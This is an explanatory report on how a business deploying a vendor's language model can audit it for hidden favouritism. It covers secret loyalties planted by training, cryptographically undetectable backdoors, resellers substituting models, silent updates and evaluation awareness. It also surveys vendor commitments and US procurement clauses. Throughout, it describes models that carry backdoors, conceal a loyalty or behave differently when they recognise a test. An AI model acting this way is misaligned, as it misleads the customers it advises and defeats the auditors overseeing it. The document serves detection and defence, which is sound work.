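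Token probabilities would help with some other methods, including one in the model-comparison study that looks for words too unlikely to appear in the model's ordinary output. But frontier models' APIs expose little or no such information, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells*. The plain-chat figure of 35.5% is therefore a better guide than 58.0% for most deployers of closed models.

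Deployers may be able to recover part of the difference. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the unusual formats, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with plain chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never used it. The improvement came when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Deployers can do this with ordinary chat messages too, but AuditBench did not test that combination, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

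Variety isn't enough, because an investigator also has to interpret the results correctly. Some test models became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. A firm reading its adviser's answers could make a similar mistake, for example by attributing a run of odd recommendations to a customer's unusual needs.

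### A loyalty with a narrow condition

Most of AuditBench's behaviours were not loyalties, and none had a condition as narrow as the defence contractor's name. A study by Lamerton and Roger, published in May 2026, comes closer. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to be loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

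The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1% of those in which a different politician stood to gain. Auditors then tried to expose the loyalty with five sets of fixed prompts, including direct questions, supplied opening words and raw text continuation. The table gives the best result from any set of prompts on any of the three models.

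| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The same, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| The same, plus the principal, but not the activation condition | 17% |

Each figure in the study comes from 30 replies, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But the zeros cover three models, five sets of prompts and three levels of auditor knowledge, for a total of 1,350 replies. It is fairly safe to conclude that these prompts do not work on these models unless the auditor knows the principal.

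The 17% is five replies out of 30, with an interval from about 7% to 34%, and it came from asking the middle-sized model directly. The other four sets of prompts revealed no loyalty in that model. However, 17% is a rate per reply, so an auditor who named the right politician and asked 30 times would very probably see the loyalty at least once. The untrained versions of the models never produced a confirmed false alarm under the same prompts. In the other cases, the auditor had no name to ask about. That is mildly encouraging for deployers, who can list the parties with an interest in their product more easily than all the circumstances that might set off a loyalty.

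Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which adapts its questions as a conversation develops. When they did not give it the principal's identity, it scored the loyal models about the same as the untrained ones. When they gave it both the principal and the condition, hand-checking found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because such extreme prompts can make a weak model say almost anything.

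To address this, the researchers used a version of the swap test. They repeated the fixed prompts, this time revealing both the condition and the principal, and then replaced the politician with four others in turn. The middle-sized model showed the behaviour in 18% of replies for the true principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who already suspected the right principal and condition could therefore confirm the loyalty, even though the raw rate was low.

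These results may not carry over to commercial models. The three test models are small by current standards. Their loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, so some of the failures may have occurred because the loyalty barely worked there, rather than because it was well hidden. A commercial loyalty is also harder to detect, since recommending one storage service over another is much less obvious than encouraging political violence. But that loyalty has to affect answers about storage to benefit the vendor, and the firm knows exactly how to ask about storage.

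### Testing a list of suspicions

Each combination of a possible principal and a possible condition is a separate hypothesis for an auditor to test. Lamerton and Roger estimate that each test might need 20 long automated conversations, so 10 principals and 100 conditions would require 20,000. They consider even a moderately broad search of this kind too expensive and advise starting with the combinations that seem most plausible.

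The cloud adviser has an easier task because each answer names a product and so shows which supplier benefits. The firm doesn't need a separate test for each party and only has to vary the conditions. It could divide its 3,000 questions among 100 conditions, 30 for each, such as customers in defence, health care, government or certain countries, or customers who already have a rival's software installed.

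Suppose the model normally recommends the vendor's storage 30% of the time, or in about 9 of 30 answers. If mentioning a defence contractor raises this to 60%, the firm should expect about 18. A condition that has no effect would produce 18 or more by chance only about 0.06% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Across 100 such conditions, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 6%, so the firm should retest any condition that reaches 18 on new questions.

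All of this depends on the list including the contractor, or at least the defence industry. A targeted test also reveals little about the model's behaviour under conditions nobody thought of. The model may also answer an artificial question differently if it detects that the question is a test.

The firm's own logs partly avoid both problems. Ten million calls would include about 100 real requests that mention the contractor. The firm can group its past recommendations by customer, industry, country and contract size, and look for groups in which the vendor's share is unusually high. Some of these high shares will have good explanations, so the firm should put the same requests to control models. This approach finds a loyalty only after it has affected customers, but nobody has to guess the condition that triggers it, as long as that condition corresponds to something the firm records.

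### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can make some backdoors impossible to detect in practice, so a better list or a cleverer investigator would not always be enough.

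"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can tell a paying applicant how to alter a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

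Under the theorem, a tester who can query both the honest classifier and the backdoored one as often as they like, but who lacks the secret key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two give different outputs. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input triggers the backdoor only if it carries the equivalent of a valid signature. Finding such an input by testing would amount to forging a signature, which computer scientists believe is infeasible. A deployer is worse off than this tester because it has no honest copy for comparison.

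The theorem applies to any classifier that a tester can only query, assuming that the signatures are unforgeable, the tester has realistic limits on computing power, and someone with the key can alter the input. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the tester still cannot tell after seeing the complete model and its training data. That result rests on further assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, and it covers two simple kinds of model, neither of which is anything like a large language model.

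They also showed that even a tester who has seen some backdoored inputs cannot make new ones. A deployer that caught one altered request would therefore not learn how to produce others. It could still replay that exact request if it had logged it in full and the vendor was still serving the same model.

Black-box audits can still detect ordinary commercial favouritism. The theorem requires the backdoored classifier to be practically indistinguishable from the honest one, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in normal data. A model that recommends its vendor's storage too often to everyday customers does not meet this requirement, because a few hundred everyday questions are enough to distinguish it from an impartial model.

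The theorem also doesn't show that every narrow loyalty can escape detection. Testers can't guess a signature, but they can guess a contractor's name, and including it in a question meets the condition just as a real customer's question would. Testers could also meet the condition in the loyal Qwen models, which was a recognisable kind of conversation. A loyalty meant to work on people who don't know about it has to respond to something they would naturally write, so auditors can trigger it too if they think to write the same thing.

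## Whether the system tested is the system that serves customers

Suppose the cloud-adviser firm tested its model in March and showed that any tilt towards the vendor was below 5 points. That result applies to a customer who asks for advice in June only if the same system answers, and it might not. The firm may buy access from a reseller that supplies a different model, or the vendor may have updated the model since March. The firm may have relied on tests of the vendor's chat product, which can behave differently from the API. The vendor's servers, or the model itself, may also treat test questions differently from customers' questions.

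### Resellers that supply another model

Some resellers are well documented. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models, for example, and OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, discloses where it sends requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied undocumented resellers, which they call shadow APIs. These services resell closed models without documenting how they obtain access, often in countries where the vendor doesn't sell. The study found 17 of them, 15 run by individuals with no verifiable identity. Researchers had used the 17 services in 187 academic papers.

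The team tested three popular resellers in depth, covering 24 endpoints (an endpoint is an address that serves one named model). Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Because the team chose services partly for their popularity, the failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market. Some of the differences could come from unreliable service, so the team calls a difference substitution only where the answers resemble those of a specific other model.

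A reseller that substitutes another model only to save money could still make the firm's favouritism test worthless. In VIBench's single requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear tilt towards Google, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest tilt of any model. If a reseller advertised Pro but served Flash, the adviser's customers would be exposed to a bias that the firm had ruled out.

### How an identity test works

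An identity test compares answers from the endpoint a firm uses with answers from a trusted reference. Much of the current work builds on Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, which treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both systems, roughly ten times each, and measures how similar any two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which their text matches. The distance between the systems is then:

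distance = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

If one model produced all the answers, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and see how often the shuffled piles are as far apart as the real ones.

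In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's open model Llama. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider learned of the work before publication.

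Anyone can download an open model such as Llama to use as the reference, but the only reference available for a closed model is the vendor's own API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this situation, based on obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. Every model gives the same answer about common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change each time. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently and other models answer differently. The consistent answer doesn't have to be correct, because the test measures agreement with the reference, not accuracy.

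The test has four steps, illustrated here with the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

1. The auditor asks the model, through the official API, to propose obscure numerical facts in fields such as chemistry and astronomy, and turns each into a short question. One example is the boiling point of a little-known compound.
2. The auditor repeats each question under different settings and keeps those that get a consistent answer. For Sonnet, 224 questions remained.
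3. The auditor puts these questions to the official API again to see how often the model disagrees with itself. Sonnet did so 1.3% of the time, or on about three questions. Since three is a small number, the test uses a cautious upper limit on the true rate (99% confidence), which here is about 4.4%.
4. The auditor puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the disagreements. If a count that high would occur less than 5% of the time at a true rate of 4.4%, the auditor flags the endpoint. With 224 usable answers, that means 16 or more disagreements, or about 7%.

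Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 models, treating each in turn as the advertised model and the others as possible substitutes. The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in the 16 controls, where the reference and the endpoint served the same model. Sixteen controls are too few to show that false alarms are very rare, because a true rate of 17% would still produce none about one time in 20. A later run on 28 endpoints with new questions also had no false alarms, which lowers that figure to about 7%.

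The team then audited 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, of which six were sold as Claude models. One platform's "Sonnet" disagreed with the reference on 44% of questions. Two of the seven flagged endpoints were close to the threshold, so a retest might clear them. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers are inconsistent with the official model, but not why. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheap version on five of them and the expensive version on one, as one would expect if resellers were substituting cheaper models to save money.

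*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester compares it with 100 answers from their own copy of the model, scoring every answer by how unexpected its words are given that copy's predictions, then finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. If the ranks bunch together, the models differ. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider would struggle to recognise them as a test. But the method requires a copy of the weights, so a deployer can't use it on a closed model.

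### What a pass leaves open

Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Evidence is mixed on whether identity tests can detect this. Gao and colleagues' test detected a range of modifications, including quantisation, with a median probability of 77%. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models the same test detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, hardly better than chance. The rank-based test almost never detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models Zhu and colleagues tried. Failing to detect quantisation probably matters less for favouritism than for quality, because a quantised model is still much the same model and likely has similar preferences.

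More sensitive tests can raise false alarms, because honest providers differ too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, apparently because of differences in software. Fang and colleagues ran the equality test on 30 honest endpoints whose system prompts, temperatures or retrieved documents varied, as they would in real products. It wrongly flagged 29, while their own test flagged none. Though they were comparing their method with a competitor's, the difference is plausible, because a system prompt changes the wording of most answers but rarely changes facts such as boiling points.

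The same robustness limits what their test can reveal about favouritism. When Fang and colleagues added a line telling 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6, every one still matched its own reference. A model instructed to recommend the vendor's storage would presumably match its reference too. The cloud-adviser firm can use an identity test of this kind to check that it is getting the model it pays for, but not to find out what instructions someone has added.

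Testing an endpoint against a reference supplied by the vendor can't show whether the reference is biased. If the official model favours the vendor's storage, an honest reseller's endpoint has the same bias and passes. A firm that buys directly from the vendor can compare the model only with the model's earlier answers. That comparison can show that the model has changed, or that it probably hasn't, but not that it was ever impartial. Even attestation, a signed statement of which model ran, wouldn't show that.

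### Silent updates

OpenAI's release notes show that it has changed models in its API without changing their names. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that can occur under the same name, including further training, quantisation, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, and a new system prompt. Any of these could alter the adviser's recommendations.

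Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to an endpoint and requested one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most changes to a model alter many of its weights, which shifts these probabilities slightly. The probabilities also vary between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

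The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. The team found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. Nobody has confirmed what the changes were. When the team asked four of the companies about earlier cases, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

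The result for OpenAI is encouraging, but it covers only models that return token probabilities, and the team set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. The method cannot be used on most of the newest closed models. A firm using one of these models could instead repeat Fang and colleagues' factual questions. When the researchers retested 11 endpoints after almost six months, ten still matched their original answers. The exception was GLM-5, whose disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

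Model names that end in "latest" carry a greater risk, because the vendor can point them at a new model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour (including flattery and reinforcing delusions) as helpful behaviour on an existing benchmark. In October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the benchmark's scenarios on the same endpoint and found roughly the opposite ratio. The sample is small, and minor differences in set-up may have contributed, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance. Although the change was for the better, a firm that had tested the endpoint in August would have been wrong about it by October. Whether the vendor must give notice of such a change depends on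 the contract.

The methods differ in what a firm needs in order to use them and in what they tend to miss.

| Method | What the firm needs | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from a trusted endpoint, or earlier answers from the same one | Under $1 per audit | Some quantised versions |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | Access to the official API | Up to $0.67 per audit, after a one-off set-up | Quantised versions and added instructions |
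| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | A copy of the model's weights | 100 short API calls, plus the cost of running the copy | Most 8-bit quantised versions |
| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | An API that returns token probabilities | $0.14 a year | Changes that leave the first token of a reply unaffected |

### The API and the chat product

Journalists and researchers often test a vendor's chat product because that is what the public uses. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how closely results from chat products match those from the API. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat product, within seconds of each other. They used new accounts, turned off personalisation, and disabled web search and other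 tools where they could.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product, but some differences were much larger. One benchmark describes a personal dispute twice, with the moral roles reversed, and checks whether the model sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 points more often in the chat product than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in the chat product, so even the ranking of two models from the same vendor may depend on whether the API or the chat product is tested.

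The team tried to reproduce the chat products by adding publicly circulated versions of their system prompts. Repeated answers then varied about as much as in the chat products, but the gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures count differences in either direction, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The team also could not verify that each pair used the same model, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than from the layers around them.

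Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and referred users to outside help far less often. GPT-5, however, behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API. A deployer therefore can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

Neither study measured product recommendations. The closest evidence is still Lehr and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o preferred its own name in ChatGPT but not through the API. A report that a chat product favours its vendor gives the cloud-adviser firm good reason to run a test, but it doesn't show that the firm's own product does the same. Conversely, if a company gives its staff the chat product, an API test that finds no favouritism may not apply to what they see.

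### When tests get special treatment

Even with the right endpoint and the right version, test questions may not get the treatment that customers' questions get. Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest provider with a simple formula:

served model = (1 − q) × advertised model + q × other model

Here q is the probability that the other model answers, which can depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. If q is the same for every request, repeated testing will usually expose the substitution. In simulations, a two-round version of Fang and colleagues' test was 95% likely to detect substitution once it affected 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. But if q is zero for everything an auditor sends, comparing answers cannot reveal what customers get. Fang and colleagues accept that their test is not guaranteed to catch a reseller that recognises every question in it.

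Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider answering monitoring queries selectively would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is fairly convincing for a large vendor whose many customers compare results. It is much weaker for an anonymous reseller, given that four of the 17 shadow APIs in Zhang and colleagues' study had closed by the time it was published.

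None of these studies caught a vendor singling out auditors. But Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests, and AI vendors already treat some requests differently for other reasons. A deployer that never asked about developing frontier models, for example, would not have triggered Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, without any action by the vendor. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some recent models write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test, but deployers can't see this if the vendor withholds the reasoning. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will understate its bias.

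How much this matters depends on the source of the bias. If a model recommends the vendor's storage because its training data contained many of the vendor's manuals, there is no obvious reason why it would stop in a test. A secret loyalty is a greater concern because whoever planted it may have trained the model to hide it whenever a prompt looks like a test, as a neat question with two matching product sheets does.

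The firm can estimate the effect by comparing 400 tidy test questions with 400 real customer questions about similar needs. Suppose the vendor's model recommends the vendor's storage in 30% of the tidy cases and 40% of the real ones, while the control models recommend it equally often in both. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. It doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, because wording alone can change recommendations considerably. Either way, the firm would know that its tidy questions understate how much the model favours the vendor when customers use it.

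### What a deployer can do

The most direct evidence comes from answers that customers have already received. Those were real requests, so the vendor can't have treated them as tests. The firm can compare the logged answers with those of control models. It can also run a limited experiment in the live service by randomising the order in which its database lists suppliers. It can't ethically show real customers a product sheet with the wrong supplier's name, so for a swap test it has to replay old requests with the names changed.

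Replayed requests look much like ordinary traffic, but the firm will usually need to remove personal and confidential details before using them. This can also remove the trigger for a hidden behaviour, such as the name of a defence contractor. Substituting another contractor's name would preserve a trigger based on the industry but not one based on a particular company. A random sample of requests, live or replayed, will also miss most rare conditions.

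The firm should run its tests from the account that serves its customers, and it doesn't need to announce them. This gives it an advantage over an official auditor, whose account the vendor may know. If the vendor's terms allow it, the firm could also ask a partner company to send the same questions from the partner's account during the same hours, to check whether the vendor treats the two accounts differently. With 400 questions from each account and a normal rate of 30%, a difference of up to about 6 percentage points could be chance. Matching results would not rule out special treatment that depends on the content of a request, because both accounts would receive it. A new account is a poor substitute for a long-standing customer's because it has no history for the vendor's systems to act on.

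If the vendor offers a choice, the firm should use a model name that includes a date, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", rather than one ending in "latest". A dated name is the vendor's assurance that the model will stay the same, and Chauvin and colleagues detected no change when they monitored a dated GPT-4o version for about six months. But the assurance doesn't cover the instructions, filters and search tools around the model, and a dated name from a reseller is only the reseller's claim about which model it serves. Vendors eventually retire old versions, and the firm then has to repeat its favouritism test on the replacement.

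Repeated probes can detect changes made while the model's name stays the same. A factual fingerprint costs so little that the firm could run one every day, but added instructions may not affect it, so the firm should also repeat some of its storage questions. If it asks 20 a day instead of 600 on the first of the month, it will ask 60 during a change that lasts three days. If that change raises the vendor's share from 30% to 60%, the vendor would receive about 36 recommendations instead of 18. A monthly test would probably miss the change, and either schedule could miss one that lasts an hour.

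Frequent testing produces false alarms, just as testing many parties does. With twelve monthly comparisons, the firm should use a stricter threshold of about 0.4% or retest before acting. It should regularly replace some of the questions, because a provider could learn to recognise a fixed set, but keep enough of the old ones that results stay comparable. If a retest confirms a change, the firm needs to run the full favouritism test again, since the probes don't show whether the new version is more or less biased than the old one.

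## What vendors promise, in public and by contract

Tests show how a model behaved on the day somebody ran them. A vendor's promise could also cover the days between tests, and the layers of the system that the cloud-adviser firm never sees. But the firm can rely on a promise only if the vendor would face consequences for breaking it, which usually means that the promise is binding and somebody could prove a breach.

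### Public commitments

OpenAI's best-known promise on this subject is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," which it made when it began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The promise appears in OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of a page whose title means "Testing ads in ChatGPT".

OpenAI's promise about advertising applies to ChatGPT, not to the API, and the advertisements appear only to logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. The promise also covers only advertisers. ChatGPT could favour OpenAI's own products or Microsoft's without any advertisement being involved, although OpenAI's broader statement that the answers are "independent and unbiased" might then be false.

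In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that few users dismissed them and that they were becoming more relevant. These findings would not reveal a change in the answers, because most people don't notice when a model steers them towards a sponsor. Comparing answers with and without the advertisement, as in the study of drug recommendations, would provide much better evidence.

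OpenAI's Model Spec also applies to the API. Its late-2025 versions list revenue for OpenAI among the goals that a model must not pursue for their own sake. But a model may pursue goals that follow from its instructions, and OpenAI's instructions outrank the deployer's. The rule therefore seems to forbid a model from deciding by itself to promote OpenAI, but it less clearly forbids OpenAI from instructing a model to do so.

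Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, is more direct. Under it, Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. For example, if Claude would normally help a journalist write a critical article, it should give the same help when the article is about Anthropic. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so specialised ones may differ. It is unclear whether the rule about Anthropic's interests extends to those of Amazon and Google, which have invested in the company and sell cloud storage.

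Both documents describe what the vendors aim for, but training can fall short. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The Haverford audit found some self-promotion in both companies' models.

Public statements can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, but it chooses its own cases. A deployer that wants compensation usually has to rely on its contract. Commercial contracts often contain an "entire agreement" clause, which is meant to stop either side from relying on promises made elsewhere. Vendors can rewrite a web page at any time, so the cloud-adviser firm should keep a dated copy of any statement that influenced its choice of model.

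### Standard API terms

Most small deployers accept the vendor's standard terms online. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms contained no warranty that a model would treat suppliers impartially. OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation and otherwise provided them "as is". Anthropic disclaimed warranties about its services and their output. Both companies excluded liability for most indirect losses and, with some exceptions, capped their liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

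A liability cap of this kind can be far smaller than the harm. Suppose the cloud-adviser firm pays its vendor $30,000 a year and advises 5,000 customers. If a bias moves a tenth of them to storage that costs $200 a year more, those customers lose a total of $100,000 in the first year. Even if the firm proved its whole case, it could recover less than a third of that from the vendor. The firm's contracts with its customers may have no such cap, in which case the firm would have to pay the difference.

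Standard terms don't usually prohibit a favouritism test, but they can restrict parts of one. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from reverse-engineering their services or using them to build competing AI models. Asking several hundred questions about storage does neither. Trying to extract the vendor's hidden instructions is more likely to break these terms, so a firm planning to do so should get permission or legal advice first.

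Publishing the results can also bring obligations. Amazon's cloud terms have long allowed customers to publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to replicate the test and let Amazon benchmark their own products. A firm that published all its questions would also have to write new ones for the next test.

Vendors give more notice of a model's retirement than of changes to a model that keeps its name. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Sixty-one days is long enough to repeat a favouritism test on the replacement. However, OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard and API, which customers used to test models, for 30 November too. A deployer that had built its storage test on those tools would have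 had to rebuild it before testing the replacement. It would do better to keep its questions, scoring script and old answers on its own systems.

Ordinary customers also have few inspection rights. Vendors' data-processing agreements often include audit rights, but these concern the handling of personal data. These rights would not let the cloud-adviser firm see what text the vendor adds to a request, or ask whether anyone had trained the model to prefer particular suppliers.

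### What US agencies must ask for

The US federal government has tried to require neutrality in its contracts for language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan. It also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

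The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out a minimum that agencies must request for every language model they buy:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
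- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

A private deployer can often find most of this on the vendor's website. The optional second tier would help the cloud adviser more. Under it, an agency that wants further assurance may ask about the system-level prompts that guide the model's answers, the kinds of output that filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias and what it found, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency may also ask what the vendor has added, such as its own system prompts, classifiers or fine-tuning. These questions cover several of the layers that a deployer can't see, though under the memo they should be limited to matters directly relevant to the two principles.

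Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This leaves agencies dependent on the vendor's account of its own model, although they may not lose much by going without the weights, since few could do much with them. An agency that buys through a reseller is in an even weaker position, because what it can learn depends on how much the developer will cooperate with the reseller.

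Under the memo's strongest provision, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives the vendor a reason to take the requirements seriously. However, an agency can terminate on this basis only after somebody has identified a violation and the vendor has refused to fix it. A vendor that corrects each fault as customers find it would probably keep the contract, whatever harm the faults had done in the meantime. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it.

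Neither principle mentions commercial interests. The adviser can recommend its vendor's adequate but expensive storage without saying anything false or expressing any ideology. An agency could argue that this recommendation lacks objectivity, but a vendor could reply that choosing between two adequate products is a matter of judgment. The truth-seeking principle would cover an invented claim about a rival's reliability, but it is a poor fit for omissions, such as the undisclosed sponsorships in the flight-booking experiments.

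### The GSA clause, from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US government. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001, to add the two principles and a long list of data protections to its AI contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addressed commercial interests in one place, which would have required contractors to provide, on request, existing documentation of known biases, including those due to "commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, or fraudulent/corrupt interests".

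The cloud-adviser firm would want to ask almost exactly this question, but the request covered only biases that the contractor already knew about and documents that already existed. A vendor that had never tested whether its model favoured its own storage could truthfully have produced nothing. Law-firm and press summaries of the later versions do not mention the request, so a buyer shouldn't assume that it survived.

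GSA revised the draft in June and issued the final text at the end of September. That text has been mandatory in new contracts within its scope since 19 October. The table compares four provisions across the March, June and final versions. It draws on the March text, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) for June, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) for the final version.

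| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the two principles | Contractors must ensure that it does, and must not intentionally embed partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; the ban on partisan judgments is gone |
| The contractor's AI suppliers | The contractor answers for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" to vet them |
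| Foreign influence | American AI systems only | That rule is gone, but foreign governments must not control the model | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

The June draft came closest to listing the ways a model can come to favour a particular interest. It would have barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data selection, fine-tuning, retrieved references, system prompts or other configuration. GSA dropped that language after strong opposition. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). BSA, a software trade association, asked GSA to limit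 the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available evaluation methods instead of the government's own undisclosed tests.

People outside the industry also criticised the principles. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" because people could interpret that phrase very differently.

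That objection is weaker against a rule on commercial favouritism. People can agree in advance on how to count recommendations of one company's storage and which models to compare them with, even if they never agree on which answers about immigration are neutral. The result still needs some interpretation, because a model may recommend a product more often on its merits. But "no more than 5 points above the control models on this test" is much easier to apply than "nonpartisan", so the US government may have chosen the harder kind of neutrality to put in a contract.

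The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This is probably essential, because Jones Walker, another law firm, judged that the major AI providers' standard terms almost certainly conflict with parts of the clause. A private deployer that negotiates a special term needs a similar rule, or the vendor's standard disclaimer may cancel that term.

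### Change notice and buyer-run tests in the final text

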